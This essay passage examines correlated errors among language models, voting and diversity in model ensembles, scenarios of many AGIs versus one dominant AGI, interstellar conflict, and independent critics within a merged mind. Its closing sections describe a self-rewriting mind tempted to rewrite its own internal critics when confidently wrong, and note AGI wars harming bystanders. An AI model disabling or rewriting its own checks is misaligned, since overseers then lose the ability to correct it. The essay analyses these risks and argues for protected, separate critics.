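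Errors in a test's answer key could also make good models appear to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited its answer key for a test of rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the questions, but dropping them changed the shared error by only about 5%. This suggests that errors in the key matter little for small models, which make many mistakes. For a model that is right 92% of the time, a few such errors could account for much of its apparent error, so the figure of 0.56 may be too high.

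People also make the same mistakes as each other, though apparently less often than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison is biased toward people because the majority of the same people set the answer key, so mistakes that most of them made were not counted. Forecasting is a fairer test because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

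Models also give similar answers when there is no right one. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. They think the published evidence still doesn't establish a hivemind, because nobody asked people the same question, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made the answers more diverse.

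Separate minds that think alike can fail people in ways that more varied minds would not. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Real differences between models help on some problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a vote among four models from different developers was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 answers from one model.

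The dangerous case is a group that agrees unanimously on a wrong answer, because nothing inside the group signals the mistake. Liu gives the chance of this as

*s*<sup>*M*</sup> · ∏ ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), with *k* = 1/*r* − 1

where *M* is the number of models, *a* their accuracy and *s* the chance that a model that errs falls for the most tempting wrong answer. The product runs over *j* from 0 to *M* − 1 and gives the chance that every model errs. Take four models that are each right 70% of the time, with *s* = 0.8. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer 0.3% of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they do so 5% of the time. The measured rate was close to zero on competition mathematics, where wrong answers scatter, and 3% on graduate science, where all four models sometimes followed the same textbook convention.

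A group can also use its differences in ways other than voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

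If 15 settlements voted together on whether a new reactor was safe, a mistaken majority would commit them all to its error, whereas if each decided separately, at least one would usually survive. This is a stronger argument for having many minds than the accuracy of their votes, but it applies only to mistakes whose effects stay local. A settlement that released a deadly virus could kill the others too.

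Adding smaller or lower-ranked models can make a group more diverse. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, and that adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the group's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two of the six most accurate models in a pool of 32 with models ranked 15th or lower. The group became more diverse and slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Part of that gain may be luck, because they chose and scored the groups on the same questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the best method for combining forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to the most accurate models.

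These measurements concern wrong answers, and a corrupted goal could be worse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats the rest, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them should be friendly and could bargain on our behalf. But this depends on the AGIs' values being independent. With 20 independent AGIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 88%. If the same training method gives all 20 the same values, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single AGI.

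### Conflict

Separate minds can also go to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many AGIs, but accept that long wars among them could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AGIs were friendly.

The worry is greatest for colonies in space. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that settlers would adapt to different worlds until they became different species with different ways of thinking. They could not easily judge one another's intentions, and no central government could police them across distances that signals take years to cross. Each colony would then have a reason to strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney notes in *Dark Skies* (2020) that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one towards it. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), which supports star travel, also asks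 whether anarchy between the stars is inevitable and whether a united colony might break up into "a multitude of warring states".

One reply is that distance protects as well as divides. Settlers ten light-years away would have little to gain from conquest, since hardly anything but information is worth sending that far. They would also have some warning. If a weapon travels a distance *d* at speed *v*, and light travels at *c*, the target sees the launch

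*d*/*v* − *d*/*c*

before the weapon arrives. At half the speed of light, the warning for ten light-years is ten years. At 99% of the speed of light it is only 37 days, and each kilogram would strike with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. Distance is therefore a good defence against slow weapons and a poor one against fast ones.

Dispersal is a better defence against fast weapons. An attacker can aim at a planet years ahead because its orbit is predictable, but not at thousands of habitats that change course. Any habitats that survive can retaliate if they know who attacked them. *MAD with Aliens?* adds that destroying a civilisation that can never be a threat brings no gain in security, while sparing it leaves open the chance of cooperation. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how a nervous colony would treat neighbours who might become a threat later, which is Torres's concern.

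Political institutions could help over shorter distances. Stapledon hoped for a "commonwealth of worlds" within the solar system, and *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) suggests that a federation would suit it best, since each world could run its own affairs while the federation prevented war between them. A federal court could work with communication delays of a few hours, but delays of years might stop it from working. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, concludes from history on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. *The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of space settlement, accuses critics of settlement of false urgency. That charge has some merit because no colony exists yet, but rules would be easier to agree on before there are rivals to bind.

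Merging would remove the danger of war only if it included everyone within reach. A merged mind cannot stretch between stars, and copies of one mind would diverge until they were as hard to trust as strangers. Stapledon's mad empires, for example, were each united internally but still fought one another. The risk of war is therefore a good argument for a common authority that can inspect and punish neighbours, but a much weaker argument for a common mind.

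### Critics inside a merged mind

A merged mind might try to get the benefits of separate judgement by keeping critics inside itself. At the end of Theodore Sturgeon's novel *More than Human* (1953), a dangerous group mind of people with unusual powers completes itself by taking in a member who acts as its conscience. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, admires Sturgeon's emphasis on different members but warns that people tend to conform to those they already identify with. Joining their brains more tightly could make this worse.

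Evidence from AI systems suggests that a mind is a weak critic of its own work. Liu had one model produce twelve answers to each of 30 competition problems and then score them. The answer it rated highest was right 30.0% of the time, while its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer that a panel of different models favoured was right 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with those candidates.

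Small changes don't make a critic independent either. When Hossain and colleagues added a second judge trained from the same base with a different random start, the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to rose by only 0.11. Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step and found that their errors became more alike. Arguments inside one model can still improve its reasoning, as the experiments in the previous section showed, but they seem to help more with slips than with things the model has learned wrongly.

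A useful critic would need different training and its own evidence. It would also have to reach its judgement before seeing the main mind's reasoning, as in Liu's panel, where each model solved the problem without seeing the others' work. The merged mind would also need to test its critics on cases where it already knows the answer, because measuring how often they disagree can mislead. When Hossain and colleagues introduced faults into only some of the judges, the average correlation between judges could fall while the majority's decisions got worse, so a mind that tracked only the correlation would have thought its critics were becoming more independent.

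A mind that can rewrite itself would find it hard to keep its internal critics independent, because it could rewrite them too. It would be most tempted to do this when it was confidently wrong, because the critics would then seem faulty. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because his sailors were separate people with wax in their ears and orders to ignore his pleas, and they would have untied him if they had heard what he heard.

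A fused mind could seal off an old copy of itself and give it the power to stop certain decisions. The copy would be immune to later corruption, but it would share every earlier mistake and understand less each year about what it was judging. Newer critics with different origins would be better judges, but they would need private thoughts and some resources that the main mind could not take away. They could share the fused mind's goals, as the staff of a merged institute do, but by the definition of fusion they would not be part of it, because their thinking would have to stay separate.
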